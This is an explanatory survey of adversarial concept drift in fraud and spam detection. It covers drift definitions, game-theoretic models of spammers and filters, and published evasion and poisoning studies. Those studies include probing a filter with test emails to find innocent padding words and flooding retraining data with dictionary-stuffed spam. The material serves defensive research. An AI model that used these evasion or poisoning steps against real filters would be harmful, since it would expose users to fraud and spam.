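# Adversarial concept drift: fraud, spam and abuse detection against opponents who adapt

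## Why detecting fraud and spam differs from other prediction

Banks, email providers and online platforms use statistical models to identify payments, messages and accounts that are probably malicious. These models lose accuracy once in use, partly because the people they catch change their methods in response. Researchers call this adversarial concept drift, and it distinguishes fraud, spam and abuse detection from most other uses of prediction. A weather forecast doesn't affect the rain, but a spam filter that blocks one kind of message gives its sender a reason to write a different one.

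### What a detection model does

A detection model is a classifier, a program that scores how likely each case is to be malicious. It bases the score on features, which are measured properties of the case, such as a word in an email or the amount of a payment. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for online purchases at Microsoft, whose features include the product name, the dollar amount and the type of device. The system approves a purchase, rejects it or passes it to a human reviewer, and it typically has 20 to 1,000 milliseconds to decide. Engineers build the model by giving a learning algorithm many past cases, each with a recorded label of "malicious" or "legitimate". For card purchases, the label often comes from a cardholder's dispute, which can reach the shop weeks or months after the purchase.

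The score leads to action only through a threshold, the level above which the model blocks a case or raises an alert. Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a legitimate case that the model treats as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious case that it lets through. A lower threshold gives fewer false negatives and more false positives, so the right setting depends on what each error costs. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, work this out for a system in production at Amazon. In their simplified version, an order of value v with fraud probability s should go through when

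s < 1 − (v·d − c) / (v·(m + d) + f)

Here m is the profit margin, d is the share of the order's value that the shop loses if the order is fraudulent, c is the cost of a human investigation, and f is the cost of troubling an honest customer. Suppose m is 10%, d is 90%, c is $5 and f is $10. The shop then accepts a $50 order if its score is below 0.33, but a $500 order only if its score is below 0.13.

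### Concept drift

A learned model is useful only as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Write X for the features of a case and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of features and label turns up. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define concept drift between two times t and u as any change in that distribution:

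P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y)

The distribution of inputs, P(X), can change, as when an advertising campaign moves honest customers from one product to another. The share of malicious cases, P(Y), can also change, as when fraudsters find a loophole and place many more orders through it. Both examples come from Mao and colleagues. The probability that a given input is malicious, P(Y|X), can change too. If thieves start to favour a type of purchase that was almost always honest, a classifier should label the same features differently.

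These changes tend to occur together. Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too. Suppose night-time orders for gift cards make up 10% of fraudulent purchases and 0.1% of legitimate ones. If one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, such an order has about a 9% chance of being fraud. If the share of fraud doubles, the chance rises to about 17%, even though neither thieves nor customers have changed what they buy. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls a change in P(Y) without a change in P(X|Y) "prior probability shift". In "covariate shift", by contrast, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not.

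Some authors use "concept drift" only for changes in P(Y|X). The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) instead defines it by changes in the joint distribution, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports that most existing definitions do the same. The broader definition suits fraud better because a single change of tactics can shift all three quantities at once.

### Drift that depends on the model

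Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift from other concept drift by three properties. First, only the malicious cases change. Second, the change depends on the deployed model, because opponents learn about that model before they try to evade it. Third, the change targets the model's errors, so it matters only if it makes the model perform worse. By the third property, a spammer who rewrites a message that still lands in the junk folder has not yet caused adversarial drift.

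*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treats spam filtering as a game between two players, explains why standard methods for handling concept drift fall short. These methods allow the source of the data to change over time, but they do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". A shop that uses one expects next month's fraud to continue this month's trend, but fraudsters will react to the model it has just retrained.

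One can write this dependence as D(model), the distribution of cases that arrives when a given model is in use. Under ordinary drift, two different models that went into service on the same day would meet the same cases. Under adversarial drift they would not. If q is the share of malicious cases, the inputs follow

P(X) = (1 − q)·P(X | legitimate) + q·P(X | malicious)

and the choice of model affects q and P(X | malicious), while the behaviour of legitimate customers stays as it was.

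Opponents can learn to evade a model without inside knowledge. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers who submit test cases as any customer could, note which ones the model accepts, and base further attacks on those. Butler and colleagues describe fraudsters who probe a shop's system for weaknesses in the same way. Fraudulent orders then tend to cluster just below the threshold for investigation, and if the shop moves the threshold, the cluster should move with it. The defender therefore partly influences the drift that follows. Sethi and Kantardzic stress this point, noting that the choice of classifier affects how attackers can evade it.

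Two bodies of theory extend the idea beyond criminals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models an institution that publishes a classifier f and people who may change their features from x to y at a cost c(x,y). Each person chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x,y). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person makes a change only if it costs less than 2. In the paper's opening example, a school uses the number of books at home to predict success, and parents respond by filling the attic with unread books. For a spammer, the cost of removing a link can be prohibitive, since a message meant to lure readers to malware loses its purpose without it.

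*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops the cost function and lets D be any fixed rule that turns a model into a distribution. This includes strategic classification as a special case, along with situations in which nobody manipulates anything. For instance, a bank that rates a borrower as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining then becomes a loop in which each new model fits the data that the previous model brought about. The paper proves that the loop settles on a stable model, one that further retraining would leave unchanged, if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and D responds only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, the loop may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that online algorithms reach stability without restrictions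 on D if their average shortfall against the best fixed model vanishes over time.

This may not offer a bank much comfort, because a stable model is the best response to the fraud it provokes, and there may still be a lot of that fraud. The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory and reacts to every model as if that model were the first, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Fraudsters remember what worked, so a bank that brought back last year's model would probably face different fraud from last year's.

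### The hard case of a holiday surge

In December a shop's customers buy more than usual and send much of it to other people's addresses. Fraudsters are also active. Mao and colleagues call the holiday season the worst time for an attack and warn that reviewers do poorer work when they have too many transactions to check. It is not obvious whether the drift in the shop's December data is adversarial.

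The seasonal surge as a whole is not adversarial drift, because the legitimate customers have changed too. The definition gives a clear answer only for the surge's separate parts. Gift buying depends on the calendar and is ordinary drift. So is extra fraud that occurs simply because stolen cards are easier to spend in a busy month, since those malicious cases would have changed under any model. A thief causes adversarial drift by making orders look like gifts after finding that the shop's model lets gifts through, or by exploiting a threshold that the shop has raised for the season. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, makes a similar distinction. It excludes adversarial drift from its account of natural drift, but allows for attackers who shape their traffic to mimic a benign change.

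These parts differ in their cause, which a log of payments does not record. To tell them apart with certainty, the shop would have to know what the thieves would have done against a different model. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* helps partly by sorting drift by its origin. In its experiments, different origins left different patterns in the distributions. The origin is presumably hardest to identify this way when an opponent deliberately copies the benign pattern.

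### How a failing model can look healthy

Opponents can respond to a detection model in several ways. Evasion means altering a malicious case so that a trained model lets it through. Poisoning means placing misleading examples or labels in the data that the defender will use to retrain the model. Displacement means moving to another target, method or channel after the defender has blocked one. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reported a pattern that fits displacement. It found that strong customer authentication, the identity check that European law requires for many electronic payments, still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that fraud that manipulates payers is rising.

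Evasion can do great damage while barely changing the figures that a bank is likely to watch. For example, a hypothetical bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments. Then fraudsters change their methods, and half of the fraud that the model used to catch gets through.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
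| Fraudulent payments caught | 900 | 450 |
| Fraudulent payments missed | 100 | 550 |
| False alerts | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| All alerts | 5,895 | 5,445 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Accuracy (share of all payments judged correctly) | 99.49% | 99.45% |

Missed fraud has grown more than fivefold, but accuracy has fallen by less than 0.05 percentage points. The number of alerts has fallen by less than 8%, which a quiet week could explain. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here because a model that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

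The cause is that fraud is rare. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only about one innocent record in 100,000. Card fraud is also rare. In their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, the EBA and the European Central Bank counted about 17.06 million fraudulent payments in 2024 among some 111.05 billion made with cards issued in the European Economic Area. That is 0.015%, or 0.068% for remote payments alone. These figures count only frauds that went through, so attempts must be more common. At a rate of 0.015%, the invented bank's model would raise about 37 false alerts for every true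 one.

The bank could watch the inputs instead, which requires no labels. But the evasion in the example altered only 450 payments in a million, and everyday variation in what people buy would easily hide that. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions. Monitors that worked without labels detected the drift whenever the inputs changed. They missed it in the extreme case, where only P(Y|X) changed, because a monitor that uses only X cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of X the same.

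The bank would see the failure in the share of fraud caught, which fell from 90% to 45%, but to compute that share it needs labels for the payments its model let through. It can't detect the failure from the alert count, which would also have dropped to 5,445 if the thieves behind those 450 payments had moved to another bank.

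## A spam filter and a spammer as players in a game

A bank that waits for labels discovers evasion only after it has lost money. It could instead try to predict what its opponents will do. Dalvi and colleagues tried this for email in 2004, when engineers usually rebuilt failing spam filters by hand. They assigned payoffs to the filter and the spammer, then computed the spammer's best move against an ordinary filter and the best filter against that move.

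### How naive Bayes scores an email

The ordinary filter in their study was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It treats each word as a feature and learns by counting. Suppose a word occurs in 20% of the spam in the training data and in 2% of the legitimate mail. Its presence then multiplies the odds of spam by ten, and the filter records the logarithm of that ratio, about 2.3, as the word's weight. Words that are more common in legitimate mail get negative weights. The score of a message x is a sum:

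log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within each class. Words aren't independent ("credit" and "card" tend to appear together), but the method still works well on many problems.

The threshold follows from the filter's payoffs. Write U(block, spam) for the value of blocking a spam message, and so on. Blocking pays when the odds of spam exceed

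[U(pass, legitimate) − U(block, legitimate)] / [U(block, spam) − U(pass, spam)]

In one set of experiments, the filter earned 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam message and lost 10 for each false positive. It therefore blocked a message only if the odds that it was spam exceeded (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, a probability of about 85%. This threshold is 1.7 on the logarithmic scale of the scores. With a false-positive penalty of 1,000, the probability must be at least 99.8%.

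### The cheapest sufficient disguise

The spammer earns something from each message that gets through and pays for each change he makes to it, in money or in lost sales. In the experiments a delivered message was worth 20, a blocked one was worth nothing, and in the simplest case each added word cost 1.

A message's gap is the distance between its score and the threshold. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that reduces the score by at least the gap. He disguises the message only if that cost is less than his gain from delivery.

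For example, a message might score 3.0 above the threshold, and each innocent word the spammer adds might lower the score by 0.9 and his payoff by 1. Delivery adds 20 to his payoff. Three words lower the score by only 2.7, so he needs four, which leaves him a net payoff of 16. A message 20 above the threshold would need 23 words, which would reduce his payoff by more than delivery adds, so he sends it unchanged and the filter blocks it.

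The choice is harder when words differ in both weight and cost, because the best combination may leave out the word with the largest effect. Dalvi and colleagues show that this is a form of the knapsack problem, which has no known method that is always both fast and exact. They round the weights to a grid, then go through the words one at a time and keep the lowest-cost way to close each possible gap. If every word costs the same, the spammer can start with the words that most strongly suggest legitimate mail.

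### Recomputing the probabilities

The filter's designer can carry out the same calculation. Disguise leaves the legitimate mail alone, and in this model it also leaves the overall share of spam alone. It changes only how often each particular message turns up as spam. If A(x) is what the spammer sends when he starts from x, the new probability of seeing a message x′ is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

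The sum includes x′ if the spammer would leave it unchanged, either because it already gets past the filter or because no disguise is worth making. The filter replaces the old probability with the new one and decides as before.

The example above shows the effect. The counts below are invented to fit the example's scores, under the assumption that no other message has the same easiest disguise.

| Per million emails | Original message | Same message with four innocent words |
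|---|---|---|
| Legitimate copies | 2 | 10 |
| Spam copies before disguise | 220 | 30 |
| Odds of spam before disguise | 110 | 3 |
| Spam copies after disguise | 0 | 250 |
| Odds of spam after disguise | 0 | 25 |

Ordinary naive Bayes blocks the original and passes the padded version, since 3 is below 5.5. The adjusted filter blocks the padded version. It passes the original because no spammer who follows the model would send it unpadded, so the two legitimate copies now reach their readers.

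A filter can't list every possible original of each incoming email. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if an incoming email x′ is the easiest disguise for some message, it is also the easiest disguise for any version of that message that already has some of the same changes. This lets the filter search outwards from x′ one word at a time, which took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average.

They tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a dictionary. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the filters made these errors:

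| Spammer's method | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adjusted filter | False positives, naive Bayes | False positives, adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Added words, charged by length | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Twenty added words were enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes. The adjusted filter missed only 93, one fewer than got through when the spammer did nothing. The adjustment helped less against synonyms, although they had been the weaker attack. Presumably a message with a few substituted words is harder to tell from ordinary mail than one stuffed with the words most typical of legitimate messages.

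These figures are close to a best case for the filter because the simulated spammer followed the exact algorithm the filter was built to counter, with the same costs and word weights. The experiment shows that a defender who can predict a disguise exactly can undo most of its effect, but it did not test whether anyone can predict what real spammers will do.

### Why repeated play never settled

Spammers keep adapting, so the researchers ran the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the simulated spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the latest mail and the filter's decisions about it, then disguised the original messages to get past that model. The filter then adjusted to the disguise and classified the new mail.

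With added words on Ling-Spam, the filter's average payoff ended up alternating between two values. The cause lies in the weights of the innocent words:

1. At the start, some group of words (call it A) is rare in spam and common in legitimate mail, so its words have the most negative weights. The spammer adds them to his messages.
2. The next model learns from mail in which group A is common in spam. Those words no longer look innocent.
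3. The spammer drops group A and adds the words that now look most innocent, group B.
4. The following model learns from mail in which spam contains group B but not group A. Group A looks innocent again, and the spammer returns to it.

The adjusted filter still did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. The cycle depends on each new model learning only from the latest round. A filter also trained on older mail would have had some record of group A's last appearance in spam, and the swings might well have been smaller.

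A resting point in this game would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one always exists in a simplified game where each possible change to a message carries a penalty of either one unit or infinity. They leave open whether the general game has one. Finding an equilibrium would be impractical in any case, because the filter has too many possible strategies. With five words, each present or absent, there are 32 possible messages and more than four billion ways to sort them into "block" and "pass".

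### What each side has to know

In the model, the spammer knows the filter's weights and threshold, and the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call the spammer's perfect knowledge "unrealistic". They point out that real spammers have to learn about a filter from prior knowledge, observation and experiment.

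Lowd and Meek's alternative gives the spammer one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and the ability to send test emails to an account behind the filter. He only has to find a message that gets through with few changes, which doesn't require reconstructing the filter. Lowd and Meek prove that, against a filter that adds up word weights, he can find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the smallest one, provided every change counts equally. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the vocabulary, and in their trials on spam filters most disguises were much closer to the optimum. The objection is therefore sound, but it does little to help the defender, since a spammer without inside knowledge can end up near the disguise that the original model predicts.

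The assumption that the designer knows the spammer's payoffs is harder to defend. Suppose a delivered message earns the spammer 20, but the designer estimates 3. The designer then concludes that no spammer would pay 4 for a disguise, so the filter treats the padded message in the example as unaltered and lets all 220 disguised copies through.

A second assumption is that the filter first learns from undisguised spam. But spammers were already inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation before 2004. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, suggest using spam from the mid-1990s as the clean sample. That might avoid the disguises, but the products on sale and the language of email have since changed for reasons unrelated to evading filters.

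The third assumption, that the spammer does not know the filter has adjusted, matters most. In the example, the adjusted filter passes the original message because its formula assigns no spam to that form. A spammer who noticed could stop disguising his messages, and all 220 copies would get through unaltered. The formula has this weakness for every message that an unsuspecting spammer would have disguised. Dalvi and colleagues leave for future work the spammer's best reply to the adjusted filter, the filter's best reply to that, and so on.

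### Leaders and followers

Later researchers tried to avoid the endless sequence of replies by using Stackelberg games, in which one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) sees it and replies. The leader can predict the follower's best reply to each possible move, then choose the move that gives the leader the best result after that reply. The chosen move and the follower's best reply to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

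Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues make the spammer the leader, who first chooses a transformation T of his messages. The filter's owner then retrains to get h_T, the best filter against T. The spammer picks the T that maximizes his profit W(T), which comes from the transformed messages that h_T still lets through. Their example is malware that sends spam from a hijacked computer, and a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails in a day. The spammer can avoid the alarm by sending fewer emails, but then he earns less. The defender can catch more malware by lowering the threshold, but at some point this flags too many innocent computers. As a result, there can be a volume of spam that the spammer has no reason to change and the defender can't profitably stop.

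Liu and Chawla also let the spammer lead. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that the filter's owner should lead instead, because a spammer who leads reveals how future mail will differ before the owner has to choose a filter, which leaves the owner with an ordinary learning problem. In their model, the owner chooses word weights w, and the spammer sees them and changes his messages, subject to a penalty for changing them. The best w gives the lowest loss after those changes.

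In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) study a version of the game in which both sides choose at the same time, and identify conditions under which it has a unique Nash equilibrium. But the filter's owner can safely play a Nash equilibrium only if the spammer plays it too, there is no other equilibrium, and the spammer has no information about the filter. The last condition fails if the spammer can send test emails.

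Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four email collections. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, then ran it on the later mail, which in some collections covered several years. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that takes no account of an opponent, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, the counts were 16 and 14. A Stackelberg filter built for the worst case, a spammer whose only aim is to harm the filter, was significantly better than the Nash filter in 2 comparisons and significantly worse in 57.

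This is better evidence than the Ling-Spam experiment because the later mail came from real senders, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adversaries. Mail also changes over several years for ordinary reasons, and a filter built to withstand altered messages may also handle those changes better. In the one collection that spanned only about three months, most of the methods performed about equally well. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew.

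Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that which side effectively moves first, and so leads, depends on who adapts faster. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers can tune their emails to it, and the filter leads. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter is soon trained against any new trick. Spammers then do best to choose the trick that will still work after retraining, which makes them the leaders.

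The provider may prefer to follow. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, following is never worse than leading, and it is strictly better if the game has no Nash equilibrium. The oscillation on Ling-Spam suggests why. If the filter can distrust word group A or B but not both, and the spammer can pad his messages with either, then whoever has to choose first, openly and without randomising, loses. Spam filtering is not usually zero-sum, but in simulations with simple classifiers, Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides did at least as well, and often better, when the provider followed.

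A provider can follow only if it learns quickly what the opponent has done. An email service whose users report spam within hours may manage this. A shop that learns of a fraudulent order weeks later cannot retrain against it until then, however fast its computers are. During those weeks its model is the leader, even if the shop did not intend it to be.

### When an equilibrium exists and what it is good for

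A Stackelberg equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. In the model of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, there is one if the set of possible transformations is compact (roughly, changes are limited in size and can reach those limits) and the spammer's profit W(T) varies continuously with T. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives similar conditions for followers who are not perfectly rational, and *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) applies a leader-follower game to malware.

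Real opponents may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists. In an earlier short paper, *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, the same three researchers state that once the players reach the equilibrium, neither has an incentive to leave it. For the spammer, this holds only if he expects the filter's owner to respond to every change he makes. If the filter stayed the same, he could often profit from a different disguise, at least for a while.

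The equilibrium is more useful for choosing features before building a system. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compared three hypothetical features, each used alone, in a population that was half malicious. The opponent earned 1 for each undetected malicious case, minus a penalty for each unit by which he had changed the feature. The starting error rates below follow from the distributions they assumed.

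| Feature | Error rate before the opponent reacts | Penalty per unit of change | Error rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 1 | 16% |
| Second | 11% | 0.45 | 13% |
| Third | 7% | 0 | 23% |

A designer who tested these features on past data would pick the third, which becomes the worst of the three once the opponent responds. The opponent leaves the first alone because it is too hard to change, but it was never very informative. The second is the best choice in the long run. Combining features did not always help. In another simulation, with 30% malicious cases, one pair of features started with an error rate of 2.3% and reached an estimated 29.7% at equilibrium, about the same as a filter that let everything through.

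The calculation requires the opponent's costs, which a defender can usually only estimate. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest running the model with several penalties to see how much the answer depends on them. In their simulations, the opponent stopped changing a feature only when the penalty exceeded some minimum, and raising the penalty much further made little difference.

Defenders can also make features harder for an opponent to change. A spammer can change the words in an email more easily than the network address it comes from. According to the short paper, checks on senders' addresses, together with a block on mail sent directly from home computers, helped reduce the share of spam in 2005. The later paper applies the same reasoning to an online lender that never verified whether applicants owned their homes. Applicants could falsely claim ownership without penalty, so the lender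 could expect the answer to lose its value as a feature. Asking for proof would make lying harder, and the lender could rerun the model with a higher penalty for a false answer to estimate whether the checks were worth their cost.

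## Spam padded with innocent words, and the risks of retraining

An email provider can wait for disguised spam to arrive, then label it and retrain its filter on it, without estimating how much effort the disguise takes. The filter then stops treating the words that spammers overuse as signs of legitimate mail. But spammers write much of the mail used for retraining, which gives them some control over the filter.

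### How a spammer finds innocent words

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, examined how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to his messages and how he could find them. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (also called logistic regression), on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. Both filters add up word weights, but naive Bayes calculates each weight separately, while maximum entropy adjusts them all together until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. On 10,000 newer emails, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when each filter wrongly blocked 10% of the legitimate mail. Some of these apparent errors came from users who had mislabelled their mail, which partly explains the high rate.

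Lowd and Meek judged each attack by the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who can't test the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made his spam more likely to be blocked, because they were already common in spam. The most common words in news articles, ordinary English and Usenet discussions helped, but he needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were common in those texts but rare in spam worked far better. The best such list got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter with 112 words, and another list did the same against a maximum entropy filter with 149.

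A spammer with an account behind the filter can replace guesswork with experiments:

1. He takes an email that passes and changes it, one word at a time, into one that the filter blocks. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold.
2. He adds a dictionary word to the version that the filter only just blocks. If the email now passes, the word is innocent. He repeats this with other words until he has enough.
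3. To find the strongest words, he also adds a suspicious word as a counterweight and sees which innocent words still get the email through.

| How the spammer chose his words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test emails (naive Bayes; maximum entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesswork with the best list | 112 | 149 | none |
| First innocent words found | 59 | 20 | 3,083; 4,262 |
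| Strongest innocent words | 29 | 9 | 61,982; 68,987 |

Sending more than 60,000 test emails can be worthwhile for a spammer with enough messages to deliver. Lowd and Meek considered even 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, though 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The more accurate filter, maximum entropy, was thus harder to beat by guesswork but much easier to beat by testing, because its largest weights were so large. Lowd and Meek put both filters on a scale where the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. The most innocent word then had a weight of −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy. Two words of that strength would get the median message past maximum entropy, while naive Bayes would require at least eight. Maximum entropy training tends to give large weights to the words that best separated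 past spam from past legitimate mail, regardless of how easily a spammer can add them. Guessing rarely turns up those few words, but a systematic search finds them. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, which was still fewer than against naive Bayes.

### One round of retraining

To test retraining, Lowd and Meek split the 10,000 newer emails in half. They disguised the spam in both halves with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 that the search had found, adding words to each message until it got past the filter or they had added 100. They then retrained the filters on the original 500,000 emails and the first half of the new ones, and tested them on the second half. They duplicated the new emails in the training data so that the older ones would not outweigh them.

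Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam when it was disguised, depending on the word list, and maximum entropy blocked almost no disguised spam. After retraining, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much disguised spam as they had originally blocked undisguised, and they did no worse on undisguised spam.

The test covers only one round, and the simulated spammer never looks for new words. The words added to the test mail came from the same list as those in the retraining mail, so the filters were tested only on the kind of padding they had been retrained on. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of duplicates that worked best on the test data, which makes the result look better than it should. They call the work preliminary and say they "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. A spammer can find a new list of ordinary innocent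 words with only a few thousand test emails, and can send many of them at once.

They found no good substitute for retraining. A provider could make the filter's answers partly random, but a spammer can repeat each test and average the results. The provider could also search for strings of unrelated words, but the spammer can hide the words in paragraphs copied from the web or use a language model to write sentences around them.

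The choice of messages for retraining also matters. A year earlier, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded one short advertisement for a spyware remover in thousands of ways and ran the versions through two free filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. CRM114 caught every version, even those with 400 added words. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into "spam", "ham" (legitimate) and "unsure", classed 943 of 1,000 versions with 100 added common English words as legitimate. Adding the original, unpadded advertisement to the training data helped little. SpamBayes still passed 735 of the 1,000 versions, and with 200 added words it passed all of them.

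A test with one message can't settle which filter was better. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a message to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Meyer (2004) reported rerunning the experiment and finding that SpamBayes did even worse against short padding. With just 10 common words added, it classed only 142 of 1,000 versions as spam, compared with all 1,000 in the original test. But the unpadded advertisement scored only 0.93 for spam in Meyer's run, compared with 1.0 in Wittel and Wu's, so the padding didn't have to lower the score as far.

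### Keeping the padding apart from the message

A filter that could separate the innocent words from the advertisement could catch padded spam without having seen the padding before. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) divided each email into several parts and trained a filter to block the email if any part looked like spam. Their best version sorted the words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups. The spammer's padding ends up in the innocent group, so it can't dilute the suspicious group.

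They put 36,674 emails in date order, divided them into 11 batches, and trained the filters on each batch before testing them on the next. In the heaviest version of the standard attack, they added 500 innocent words to half of the spam. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the mail it blocked was spam.

| Filter | Spam caught, no padding | Spam caught, 500 words added to half the spam |
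|---|---|---|
| Split into word groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split into top and bottom halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

How well the halves method works depends on where the spammer puts the padding. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the innocent words through the message, it caught only 50.6%. Sorting by word group avoids that problem, but it misses slightly more spam when nobody is padding. When they instead ignored innocent words altogether, padding had no effect, but the filter caught at most about 76% of the spam, so a filter can't simply discard the evidence that spammers can fake most easily.

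Finally, Jorgensen and colleagues simulated a spammer with perfect knowledge by adding every innocent word that the filter used to every spam message. The word-group filter caught 74.3% of the spam, but more than a fifth of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Logistic regression caught 5.7% of the spam. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, although they thought no real spammer would know so much.

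They also repeated the retraining test. When half of the spam in the training data contained 10 innocent words, logistic regression caught about a third more spam under the heaviest padding. With 30 words instead of 10, padding made a message more likely to be caught. But they warn that retraining this way works only if later spam contains the same words, as it did in their experiment.

### Poisoning a filter with real spam

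If a filter learns to treat innocent words as signs of spam, it may start to block legitimate mail that contains them. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that an attacker could cause this deliberately. They imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can send emails but has no control over their labels. His emails enter the training data correctly labelled as spam.

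Like naive Bayes, SpamBayes scores each word by its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail. In simplified form, if a word appears in a share s of spam and a share h of legitimate mail, its score is

s / (s + h)

Suppose "meeting" appears in 5 of 5,000 spam emails and 100 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.05, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If the attacker sends 100 emails that contain the word, it appears in 105 of 5,100 spam emails, and its score rises to 0.51, so it no longer helps distinguish spam from legitimate mail. Emails that each contain an entire dictionary have the same effect on nearly every word.

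Nelson and colleagues added 101 such emails, each containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, to a training set of about 10,000 emails. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. They judged that most users would then be better off without the filter, and a user who turns it off receives all the spam. Emails filled with words from an ordinary English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in emails.

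The attacker controlled only 1% of the messages in this test, but a much larger share of the words. When the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined. At 1%, the ratio would be about three to one. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of words a filter learns from any one email, which would remove much of this advantage.

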